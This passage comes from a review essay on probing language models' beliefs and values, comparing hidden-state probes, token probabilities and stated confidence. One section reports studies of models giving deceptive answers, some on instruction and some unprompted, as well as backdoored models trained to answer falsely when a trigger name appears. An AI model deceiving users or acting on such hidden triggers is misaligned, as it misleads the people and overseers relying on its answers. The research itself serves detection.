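The probe always did better, but only by about one percentage point on BoolQ. Its big advantage was on CREAK, where the token probabilities barely beat guessing. A strong offset could cause such low accuracy even if the margins ranked the claims well, and accuracy alone can't rule out that explanation. Liu and colleagues thought better prompts probably existed, especially for CREAK.

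They sorted the disagreements into three kinds. In confabulation, the token probabilities give high confidence to a wrong answer while the probe's confidence is low. In heterogeneity, each method does well on a different set of questions. In "deception", both methods give high confidence but only the probe is right. They put that word in quotation marks because they make no claim about the model's intentions.

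On BoolQ and SciQ, the token probabilities and the probe rarely contradicted each other confidently, and the token probabilities were right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and it also had many cases in which the probe was wrong.

Better calibration explained much of the probes' advantage. Suppose a model has almost no information about 100 questions. Its token probabilities might give 95% to answers that are right 50 times, while the probe gives 55% to answers that are right 55 times. The probe's five extra correct answers wouldn't show that the model's internal states contained the answers to all 100.

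Labelled examples also affected the comparison. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on correct question–answer pairs, the trained model's token probabilities beat the probe on the original model by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK, but the probe stayed ahead by 1.7% on BoolQ. The gains from averaging the two methods also show that the token probabilities contained some information the linear probe missed.

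### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Recognising that an answer is wrong doesn't require knowing the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore compared many answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

K = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs

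K is close to an AUC calculated within one question, except that a tie counts as a wrong ranking. A K of 1 means every correct answer outranks every incorrect one.

K depends on how the researcher scores the answers. An external score uses only token probabilities, while an internal score can use the hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a significantly higher average K than any external score does.

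In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, which gave 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
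| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The probability of writing each answer ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so it correctly orders three of the eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Averaging over the length of the answer reduces this to two of eight. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and ties it with "BMW Group", and it ranks "Volvo" above two. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

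The probe scores even the correct answers below 0.5, but K depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting every score by the same amount can't lower it. The main explanation for the model's wrong answers in the logic test therefore doesn't apply here.

### How large the gap was

Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions about who someone married, who made a product, which label released a record and who wrote a book. They chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model gave its most probable answer to every question and then 1,000 more at a temperature of 1. The dataset's correct answer was missing for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it. Another language model graded all the answers.

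The researchers trained the probe, a linear classifier, on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer. Its average K was significantly higher than that of every output measure for all three models and all four subjects. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

P(True) was the best output measure in every case. Llama's gap was small only because of P(True); the other two measures were much further behind the probe. For short factual answers, asking models whether an answer is true worked better than scoring the answer's own probability. Gekhman and colleagues also asked the models to write a numerical score, as Wagner and Abend recommend, but this performed poorly.

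Most surprisingly, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one for 9% of the questions, even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter definition that also required the model's probability for the correct answer to be below 1%.

This knowledge is hard to use. The models' most probable answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the candidate with the highest answer probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%, but a real user wouldn't have those answers. They didn't include P(True) in this comparison, so it's unclear how much of the probe's gain required access to the hidden states.

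The comparison may also favour the probe because it learned from labelled answers on the same four subjects. P(True) here is the plain probability of "True", not the margin between "True" and "False". Suppose one answer gets 0.60 for "True" and 0.10 for "False", and another gets 0.65 and 0.30. The plain probability ranks the second answer higher, but the margin ranks the first higher (1.79 against 0.77). If the valid mass varies between answers, some of the gap between the probe and P(True) could come from using the plain probability.

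### What visible features can explain

A probe's success means little if someone could do as well by looking at the text. Villuri and colleagues checked for this in a second experiment, in which the models wrote their own logical conclusions. They compared probes with a simple classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

When the researchers graded the answers by keywords, the visible features had an AUC of 0.870 on new problems, compared with 0.856 for the probe. They then had two other language models grade the answers more carefully. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the visible features reached 0.947 under strict grading, while the probe reached 0.818. Combining the visible features with the probe didn't help. The visible features did well because the models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which anyone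 could see.

Keyword grading counted 15.7% of the answers as correct, while strict grading counted 5.5%. A keyword grade depends partly on visible features of the text, so a probe can predict the grade from those features without detecting whether the conclusion follows. Even before the models began to answer, four measures of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success better than any probe.

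The probe kept a small advantage in Villuri and colleagues' main test, which removed this source of error by allowing the model to answer only "YES" or "NO", so they don't conclude that the hidden states contain nothing useful. In that test, the 4-billion-parameter model misjudged 82 conclusions, and a probe got 63% of them right.

This is a serious problem for studies that pool answers to many questions and train a probe to pick out the correct ones. It is less serious for Gekhman and colleagues, who compared answers within each question. Question difficulty is then the same for every candidate answer, so it can't affect the ranking. The answers were also short names, which leave less room for fragments, and the researchers graded them against a known answer.

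But the probe could still have relied on visible features, by learning to recognise answers that are typical of the model. The correct answers in its training data were the model's most probable ones, while the wrong answers were sampled at a high temperature. That shortcut would not help with answers the model never wrote, so it is an unlikely explanation for the 9% of questions described above.

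A preference for complete, official names is harder to rule out. The dataset supplied the missing answers, and its "Volvo Buses" looks more official than Gemma's "Volvo". A baseline that used only the candidates' text would show how much such a preference could explain, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

### How much survives in the logits

The distinction between internal and external scores also depends on how many logits the researcher uses. In the study of questions about pictures, Fedzechkina and colleagues trained probes on different numbers of logits from the first token of the reply. The table gives the range over three models for computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. "Noise" is visual distortion that the researchers added to the picture, and "colour" is the colour of the object in the question.

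| Input to the probe | Error for noise level (1.00 = no information) | Accuracy for colour (chance = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "No" logits | 0.77–0.78 | 0.14 |
| All forms of yes and no, about 10–13 logits | 0.10–0.39 | 0.29–0.41 |
| Top 30–40 logits | 0.08–0.17 | 0.60–0.84 |
| Top 500–600 logits | 0.02–0.03 | 0.78–0.85 |
| Best layer of hidden states | 0.01 | 0.78–0.85 |

The researchers write that the top two logits predict noise with high accuracy, but their error of 0.77 is only about a quarter lower than the error with no information. These two logits revealed almost nothing about colour. Including the other spellings of yes and no made a large difference, so the separate spellings carry information that summing them into one reading removes.

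Noise made the models more likely to answer "No" even when the object was present, and at the highest noise levels their accuracy on pictures containing the object fell towards 0. A low margin can therefore mean that the object is absent or that the picture is too noisy for the model to detect it. A probe given only the two logits has little chance of distinguishing these cases, which is probably why it recovered so little about the noise.

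The probes did almost as well with several hundred logits as with the hidden states. This is expected because each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state. A model may have a few thousand of those numbers and over a hundred thousand logits, so the state can generally be recovered almost exactly from the full set of logits.

If an external score may use every token probability, as the definition in *Inside-Out* allows, then nothing in the final hidden state is hidden. Only information that is present in earlier layers and lost by the last one would count as hidden. Gekhman and colleagues showed only that a probe finds information that three common output measures miss. A classifier trained on a few hundred logits might close much of the gap between the probe and those measures, but they didn't test one.

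### Ordinary questions and common misconceptions

P(True) does well on some kinds of question and fails on others. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with internal measures on several sets of questions. One was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite a common misconception, each with correct and incorrect answers. The models read these answers instead of writing their own. The table gives each method's AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, including the label-free method by Burns and colleagues.

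| Model | P(True) | Method by Burns and colleagues | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

On misconceptions, the original claim by Burns and colleagues holds in these four models, since their label-free method beat P(True). A probe trained on labelled answers did even better.

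Internal measures had almost no advantage on ordinary questions. Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2 7B on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. P(True) had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95, while an internal measure had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.97. On misconceptions, the same internal measure had an AUC of 0.93 and P(True) only 0.48. The P(True) score is lower than the 0.64 in the table, and the researchers don't explain the difference in the main text, but both scores are far below those of the internal measures.

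For the internal measure, the researchers reduce the hidden states to a few dimensions, average those of correct and incorrect answers separately, and check which average a new answer is closer to. In GPT-2, 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90% of the AUC obtained with the full training data.

P(True) fails on misconceptions because a model trained on text that often repeats a myth may give a high probability both to the myth and to the answer that it is true.

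It is less clear whether the probe tracks truth or has learned what myths tend to look like. Cho and colleagues ruled out some simple shortcuts. A probe that used only the length of the answer had an AUC of 0.54, and the full probe still reached 0.926 on paraphrases it had not seen. But a paraphrased myth is still a myth, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Results on other datasets suggest that the probe had learned something fairly specific. Probes trained only on misconceptions had average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the ordinary questions, which is close to guessing for most models. On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, meaning they tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the hidden states did contain the information, but along a different direction.

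Training on several datasets at once raised the average AUC on ordinary questions to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models, which suggests that the directions have something in common. But the average covers only the ordinary datasets, so it doesn't show whether a probe trained on ordinary facts would detect a misconception. That test would be more convincing, because such a probe couldn't have learned what myths look like.

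On ordinary factual questions, P(True) is nearly as good as a probe and needs no training data. On questions that many people get wrong, it can be no better than guessing, and the margins can't be used to spot the errors because the model is confident even when it is wrong. Researchers could at least detect this problem by including a small set of known misconceptions among their questions.

### Token likelihood and deception

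A model may have absorbed misconceptions from its training text, but it can also give a misleading answer because its instructions or the situation call for one. In *Confidently Deceptive*, first posted in July 2026, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues looked for signs of hesitation in the token probabilities of Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash when the models gave such answers.

They averaged the probability of every token the model wrote, including its reasoning:

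average likelihood = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

In a set of 100 ethical dilemmas, telling the models to give a false answer lowered this average by 0.047 to 0.068 in GPT-OSS and by 0.016 to 0.029 in GLM, but raised it by 0.017 to 0.038 in Qwen. Asad and colleagues conclude that the direction of the change depends on the model and that deception has no common signature.

This is not very surprising, because the average mostly measures how predictable the wording is, and a false answer can be as fluent as a true one. The average is also a different quantity from a yes/no margin. The researchers measured P(True) separately by showing the model its answer in a new conversation without the original instructions.

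They also studied cases where the model deceived without being asked to. In one scenario, the model plays a salesperson who has to describe counterfeit fashion so that customers believe it is authentic. Another language model read the reasoning and reply in each case and judged whether the reply was deceptive. The table gives the AUC for detecting deceptive replies on two benchmarks, DeceptionBench and MASK. "Stated belief" is the model's own rating, in the same reply, of how likely its answer was to be correct.

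| Signal of deception | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stated belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Low P(True) | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| Low average likelihood | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 |

Average likelihood was usually the weakest signal, but it beat P(True) for GLM on MASK. It also beat stated belief for GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench, by 0.754 to 0.600, although that result is based on about 30 deceptive replies.

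Stated belief worked better here than in the tests by Gekhman and colleagues, where written scores did poorly. The models here are newer and reason before they answer. They often write in their reasoning that an answer is false, so their rating may just repeat that conclusion. Reasoning doesn't help in this way with obscure facts about record labels.

Stated belief can fail to identify false answers that a model was trained to give. Asad and colleagues tested six models that other researchers had trained to answer yes/no questions wrongly whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of them, versions of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B, rated their false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be correct on average. In that version of Qwen, neither low stated belief nor low average likelihood distinguished false answers from correct ones better than chance. Both signals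 did better than chance in the other five models, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.85 for stated belief and 0.70 to 0.98 for average likelihood.

### Whether a probe measures belief

Probes may not measure belief either, although they are an attractive alternative when a model's own account is unreliable. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) assume for the sake of argument that models have beliefs and ask how to measure them. With people, we can compare what they say with what they do. For example, someone who keeps buying shares in an index probably believes that it will rise. A language model's behaviour consists only of text, and everything in the prompt can influence that text, so we can't use a prompt to find out what the model believes independently of the conversation.

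They tested a kind of probe introduced by Azaria and Mitchell on LLaMA 30B, using simple statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. To check that a probe had not just learned one subject, they trained it on some subjects and tested it on another. It was correct on 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts and 72% to 77% of statements about companies, depending on the layer.

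They then negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% for scientific facts and between 43% and 56% for companies. When the original statements and negated statements from the other subject were added to the training data, accuracy rose only to between 53% and 63%.

Someone who believes a statement should normally reject its negation. Accuracy well below 50% suggests that the probe gave high values to both a statement and its negation, perhaps because "earth", "orbit" and "sun" are associated. Laubrock's probe made a similar mistake with statements about cities and countries. More negations in the training data would probably help, as Levinstein and Herrmann accept, but the probe could still rely on some other feature that correlates with truth only in the training data. Three years later, Cho and colleagues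 found near-random transfer in newer models, which shows that this worry was justified, although they did not test negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann leave open the possibility that language models have beliefs. They reject some well-known arguments against it, because tracking the truth can help a system achieve other goals, including predicting text. They think whether a particular model tracks the truth is largely an empirical question.

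Part of that question is whether the model uses the information that a probe finds, which the probe's success alone doesn't show.

One way to test this is to change the hidden states and see whether the answers change. Cho and colleagues added the probe's direction to Qwen2 7B's hidden states while the model answered questions about misconceptions. The error rate fell from 56% to 52%, and subtracting the direction raised it to 61%. Random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. Five other models showed the same pattern, and the total effects ranged from 2.8 to 10 points across all six.

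So the direction has some effect on what the models write, but the effect is small compared with how well the probe separates the answers. The push might also work by making a model more cautious about popular claims in general. In another test, the researchers removed the direction from the hidden states and could then detect correct answers no better than chance. This shows that the detector depends on the direction, but it does not show whether the model does.

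Asad and colleagues could easily decode information about deception from models' hidden states, but could not show that this information was active when the models wrote deceptive replies. They trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen and GPT-OSS while the models judged whether a reply was deceptive. The probes predicted the deception labels with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.96. When the same directions were applied to the hidden states from when the models had written the replies, the AUCs were only 0.66 to 0.69, and many random directions performed just as well. The information may have been present in a form that this test missed, or it may arise only when someone asks the model for a judgement.

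## Value judgements: whether the answer reflects a stable internal state

Value statements have no answer key, but researchers can look for a pattern in a model's hidden states that tracks its support for a statement, and test whether that pattern stays the same when the format or subject changes. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found such a pattern in eight open models. They believe it represents both what a model rates as good and what it treats as true. If they are right, a "Yes" to a value statement could reflect either.

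### One direction for support and opposition

Most of the analysis concerns Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model responded to 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", in two formats. In one, it answered A for support or B for opposition. In the other, it gave a rating from 0 for complete opposition to 9 for complete support.

The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer, and applied principal component analysis. A hidden state consists of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The analysis finds the direction along which the points for many statements are most spread out, called the first principal component. A point's position along that direction is a single number, its projection. The analysis doesn't use the model's answers, so this direction could have reflected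 something other than support and opposition, such as the topics of the statements. To make support and opposition stand out, the researchers calculated the component from 134 statements, about half of which the model supported.

At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variance in the hidden states. Projections onto this direction correlated with the model's final choice at 0.892, while no other component had a correlation above 0.3. The direction calculated from the ratings correlated with the one from the letters at 0.761. The researchers chose layer 28 because the two formats agreed best there.

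To test whether the direction affects the answer, Lu and colleagues added multiples of it to the model's hidden states, a technique called steering. They took the direction from the value statements and applied it while the model judged whether news headlines were positive (M) or negative (N). Steering towards support made the model call more headlines positive, and steering the other way had the opposite effect. Ratings from 0 to 9 shifted in the same way. Steering also changed the answers to the value statements, but that is weaker evidence, because the researchers had limited the steering strengths to a range in which those answers changed steadily.

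### Approval and assent on one axis

The researchers then had the model judge simple factual statements, such as "'a' comes before 'b' in alphabetical order", and answer "right" or "wrong". They calculated the main direction for this task separately and projected the same hidden states onto both directions. The two sets of projections correlated at 0.995. Similar comparisons gave 0.988 for sums such as 1 + 2 = 4 and 0.964 for words with good or bad meanings. The researchers named the direction the valence-assent axis, where valence means how good or bad something is and assent means accepting a claim.

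The two directions are not almost identical, even though their projections have a correlation of 0.995. Suppose the hidden states of true statements lie near (3, 4) and those of false statements near (−3, −4). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but their projections correlate almost perfectly, because the first gives values near 3 and −3 and the second gives values near 4 and −4. This can happen whenever the statements fall into two tight groups and both directions separate them.

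The directions themselves have a correlation of 0.640 for the alphabet task and 0.556 for the good and bad words, which correspond to angles of roughly 50 and 56 degrees. Two random directions in such a large space would be almost at right angles, so the overlap is substantial but far from complete.

The table compares the value direction with the alphabet direction in all eight models. The AUC columns show how well projections in the alphabet task predicted the model's own answers and the correct answers.

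| Model | Correlation of projections | Correlation of directions | AUC, own answers | AUC, correct answers | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.947 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.950 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
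| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.995 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.994 | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.988 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

In all eight models, the letter and rating formats gave similar directions for value statements, with correlations of at least 0.70, and steering shifted the judgements of headlines. In seven of the models, the projections matched the model's own answers better than they matched the truth. The axis therefore seems to reflect what a model accepts, whether or not it is correct.

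A shared direction would make yes/no answers about values ambiguous. A model might say "Yes" to "Family is the foundation of society" because it approves of strong families or because it accepts the sentence as a description of how societies work. The paired correction from the section on wording can't separate the two, because negating the statement reverses both. If approval adds 1 to the margin, assent adds 3 and the offset is 2, the margins are 6 for the statement and −2 for its negation, so the estimated content is 4. The results would be the same if approval added 3 and assent added 1.

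Unpleasant facts would test whether the margin mixes approval with assent. If both raise the margin for "yes", a model should affirm "Smoking causes cancer" less strongly than an equally familiar fact about something pleasant. Lu and colleagues used facts about the alphabet and arithmetic, which are neither good nor bad, so their results don't show how large the effect would be.

### The coming answer as a rival explanation

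The direction might instead represent whether the model is about to answer yes or no. The researchers took the hidden states at the last token before the answer, where one would expect to find this information.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that probes could predict from the hidden state before the answer whether two models would say "True" or "False". When they told Llama 3.1 8B to judge statements incorrectly, its accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%, but probes could still predict its answers. They trained a separate probe for each instruction, so their results don't show whether any single direction in the hidden state follows the truth or the answer. Applying a probe trained on honest answers to the dishonest ones would help to settle this.

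Some of the controls used by Lu and colleagues rule out the simplest form of the rival explanation, that the direction merely favours one token. They derived the direction from answers of A and B, but it also worked with M and N and with digits. They also had the model choose between two words after a meaningless string of Xs. Steering strongly affected 80 pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect" (slope 0.795), but had no significant effect on 20 neutral pairs such as "banana" and "apple" (slope 0.03). However, steering that favoured affirmative answers would give the same result, because neither "banana" nor "apple" is an affirmative answer.

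Steering along the direction also changed the model's reasoning. When the model had to reason before answering whether toads are frogs, steering towards "No" made it write about the differences between them, while steering towards "Yes" made it write that toads belong to the same group as frogs. When the model was asked to critically evaluate controversial statements, with no fixed answer options, steering moved both its arguments and its conclusions from opposition to support. These results are evidence that the direction does more than select the answer token. A general tendency to affirm or deny could still explain them, since the steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning. In one example, the steered model correctly reasoned that "house" comes before "ice" in the alphabet, then answered "right" to the claim that "ice" comes first.

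The prompts listed by Lu and colleagues don't separate the two explanations, because the affirmative answer always means support, positive sentiment or truth. Asking whether a sum is *wrong* would separate them. If the model accepts the sum, its assent should stay high while its upcoming answer changes to "no".

In the table's row for Qwen2.5 72B, the projections separated true from false statements almost perfectly, although only 78% of the model's answers were right. This is hard to reconcile with the rival explanation, because a direction that represented only the answer the model was about to give should have reproduced the model's mistakes.

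Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a link between preference and truth when the models were not asked for a yes/no answer. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to do, and trained probes to predict how strongly each model preferred a task. The probes gave true statements higher scores than false ones, both when a user asked the model to repeat the statement and when the statement was already in the model's reply. The average scores differed by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen, which corresponds to AUCs of roughly 0.91 and 0.82 if the scores are normally distributed.

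Whether the model is about to say "Yes" or "No" can't explain this result. However, a helpful assistant may prefer saying true things to saying false ones, which would connect truth with preference even if the model represented "good" and "true" separately. The researchers also used different models and a different method to find their direction, so it may not be the one that Lu and colleagues found.

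In Gemma, steering along the preference direction changed the rate at which the model chose the favoured task from about 1% to 99%. But when a prompt made the model play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, the reverse of the usual order. A direction can therefore reliably control a model's choices even though the values it expresses depend on the role the model is playing.

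### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied stability by testing whether a model's preferences were consistent with one another. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, with each pair in both orders, and told them to reply with only "A" or "B" for the one they preferred.

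The researchers sampled written answers, usually ten per prompt at a temperature of 1, although reading the first token's probabilities would have suited this format, at least in the 18 open models. Ten samples give only a rough estimate for one pair, but combining many pairs removes much of the noise. In tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, changing the temperature hardly affected the average utilities, while the number of samples had a larger effect.

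To combine the choices, Mazeika and colleagues gave every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. They assumed that this number varies around an average μ with variance σ² each time the model makes a choice. The probability of preferring x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier for the logic test. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(0.8), or about 79%. The researchers fitted the averages and variances to the observed choices and tested how well they predicted other choices.

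The fit improved steadily as models became larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. But coherence is weak evidence of values, because any consistent scoring rule produces coherent preferences. For example, a model that always chose the outcome with the longer description would never produce a cycle.

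They also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from hidden states, and in larger models the probes' utilities predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted ones did. The probes used hidden states from one outcome at a time, so they couldn't simply detect a coming "A" or "B". But they could have relied on the subject of the text, since recognising a gift or a disaster is enough to predict many preferences. Gilg and colleagues checked for this in their study of task choices. Probes on the models' own hidden states did better than probes on a separate text encoder, a model that turns text into numbers representing its content, so subject matter alone doesn't explain their result.

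### Indifference and the letter A

When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" regardless of which option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always pick A" as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow it. They average the answers from the two orders, which counts this pattern as an even split. This made the utilities fit much better.

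A constant preference for the letter A would produce the same pattern. It would determine the answer only when the two outcomes are close in value, and averaging would help in that case too. But the letter bias might hide a moderate preference, which averaging the margins would recover, as in the earlier example of label bias. Reading the open models' logits could therefore have distinguished indifference from a hidden preference.

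Other researchers have tested how models answer when they can express indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o compared lives in the same countries on two rating scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and their rates of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%.

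These results show that a forced choice can turn near-indifference into a ranking. They don't prove that the models are indifferent, because a model that has learned to treat people equally in what it says would probably also answer "No preference". Mazeika and colleagues anticipate this, writing that a model may deny a bias when asked about it directly.

### Utilities in other contexts

The way researchers calculate an exchange rate between lives also makes it sensitive to small changes. Mazeika and colleagues describe the utility of N lives in a country with the curve

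U(N) = a ln(N) + b

If two countries have the same slope *a*, the numbers of lives with equal utility have the ratio

N₁ / N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / a)

With a slope of 0.5, a difference of 1.15 between the two values of *b* gives an exchange rate of about 10, and a difference of 1.5 gives about 20. A modest change in the fitted utilities can therefore double the exchange rate.

Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed similar across languages, phrasings and option labels, and when they placed the questions inside long software logs unrelated to the choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead made the choice part of a writing task, such as a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. They tested five models on 50 outcomes and let the models reason briefly before choosing.

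The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates as ratios of utilities, with "no change" set to 0. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some pairs varied far more, but a ratio can become huge just because one utility is close to 0. When they compared human lives with large sums of money, the highest rate was still about 1.9 times the lowest.

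Context can affect conclusions about a model's safety. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. Asking the question without any context also gave distinctive results, so Trhlik and colleagues argue that the answers without context don't reveal a neutral set of values underneath the others.

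The weak link between survey values and rated actions, discussed earlier, suggested that even a stable ranking may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models. They fitted utilities to the models' forced choices, and these utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome high in half of the prompts and low in the other half.

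Other models judged the writing without seeing the promised outcome. They preferred the version written for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the writing models were urged to try harder, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the writers were capable of better work. A promise to fund something plainly harmful made the writing worse. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. Their test measured only writing quality, so a preference could still matter when a model chooses directly between two actions.

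### Stated beliefs and medical decisions

Another way to test whether an answer reflects an internal state is to check whether it accounts for the model's decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested beliefs about medical diagnoses this way. They described a patient to a model and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same description and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They knew which patients had the condition but did not tell the models.

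The first test is whether the stated probability reflects all the information the model used in its decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a condition, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses 40 of the patients, of whom 20 have the condition, and rules it out for the other 60, of whom 10 have it. The stated probability is well calibrated, but 50% of the patients the model diagnosed have the condition, compared with 17% of the others. If the stated probability reflected all the information behind the decisions, these rates would be equal, so the model used information that the probability left out.

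The second test is whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Neither test requires the researcher to know how much weight the model gives to a missed diagnosis or a false alarm. This is an advantage over many tests of human beliefs, which assume people want a particular reward.

Yamin and colleagues used data on heart disease and diabetes, along with two expert-built statistical models of fever and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of task and model failed the first test, but most of the failures were small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of 5% to 6% for the two GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. In the second test, decisions clearly moved with the stated probability in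 nine combinations. Six more were compatible with a weaker relationship, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it.

A model can fail the first test without withholding information. It may round its stated probability to 30% when its decision depends on a finer difference. The stated probability may also vary between runs, in which case the decision provides a second, partly independent measurement. Passing both tests would show only that the model's decisions look like those of a roughly rational agent with the belief, not that the model itself holds it.

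The models stated their beliefs as numbers in text, so the study doesn't show whether token probabilities would explain the decisions better. A researcher could run the same tests with token probabilities by asking the model whether the patient has the condition, reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and checking whether the decision adds information beyond them. Rounding and sampling noise wouldn't affect these probabilities, so any added information would be stronger evidence that the decision depends on something the yes/no answer doesn't capture.
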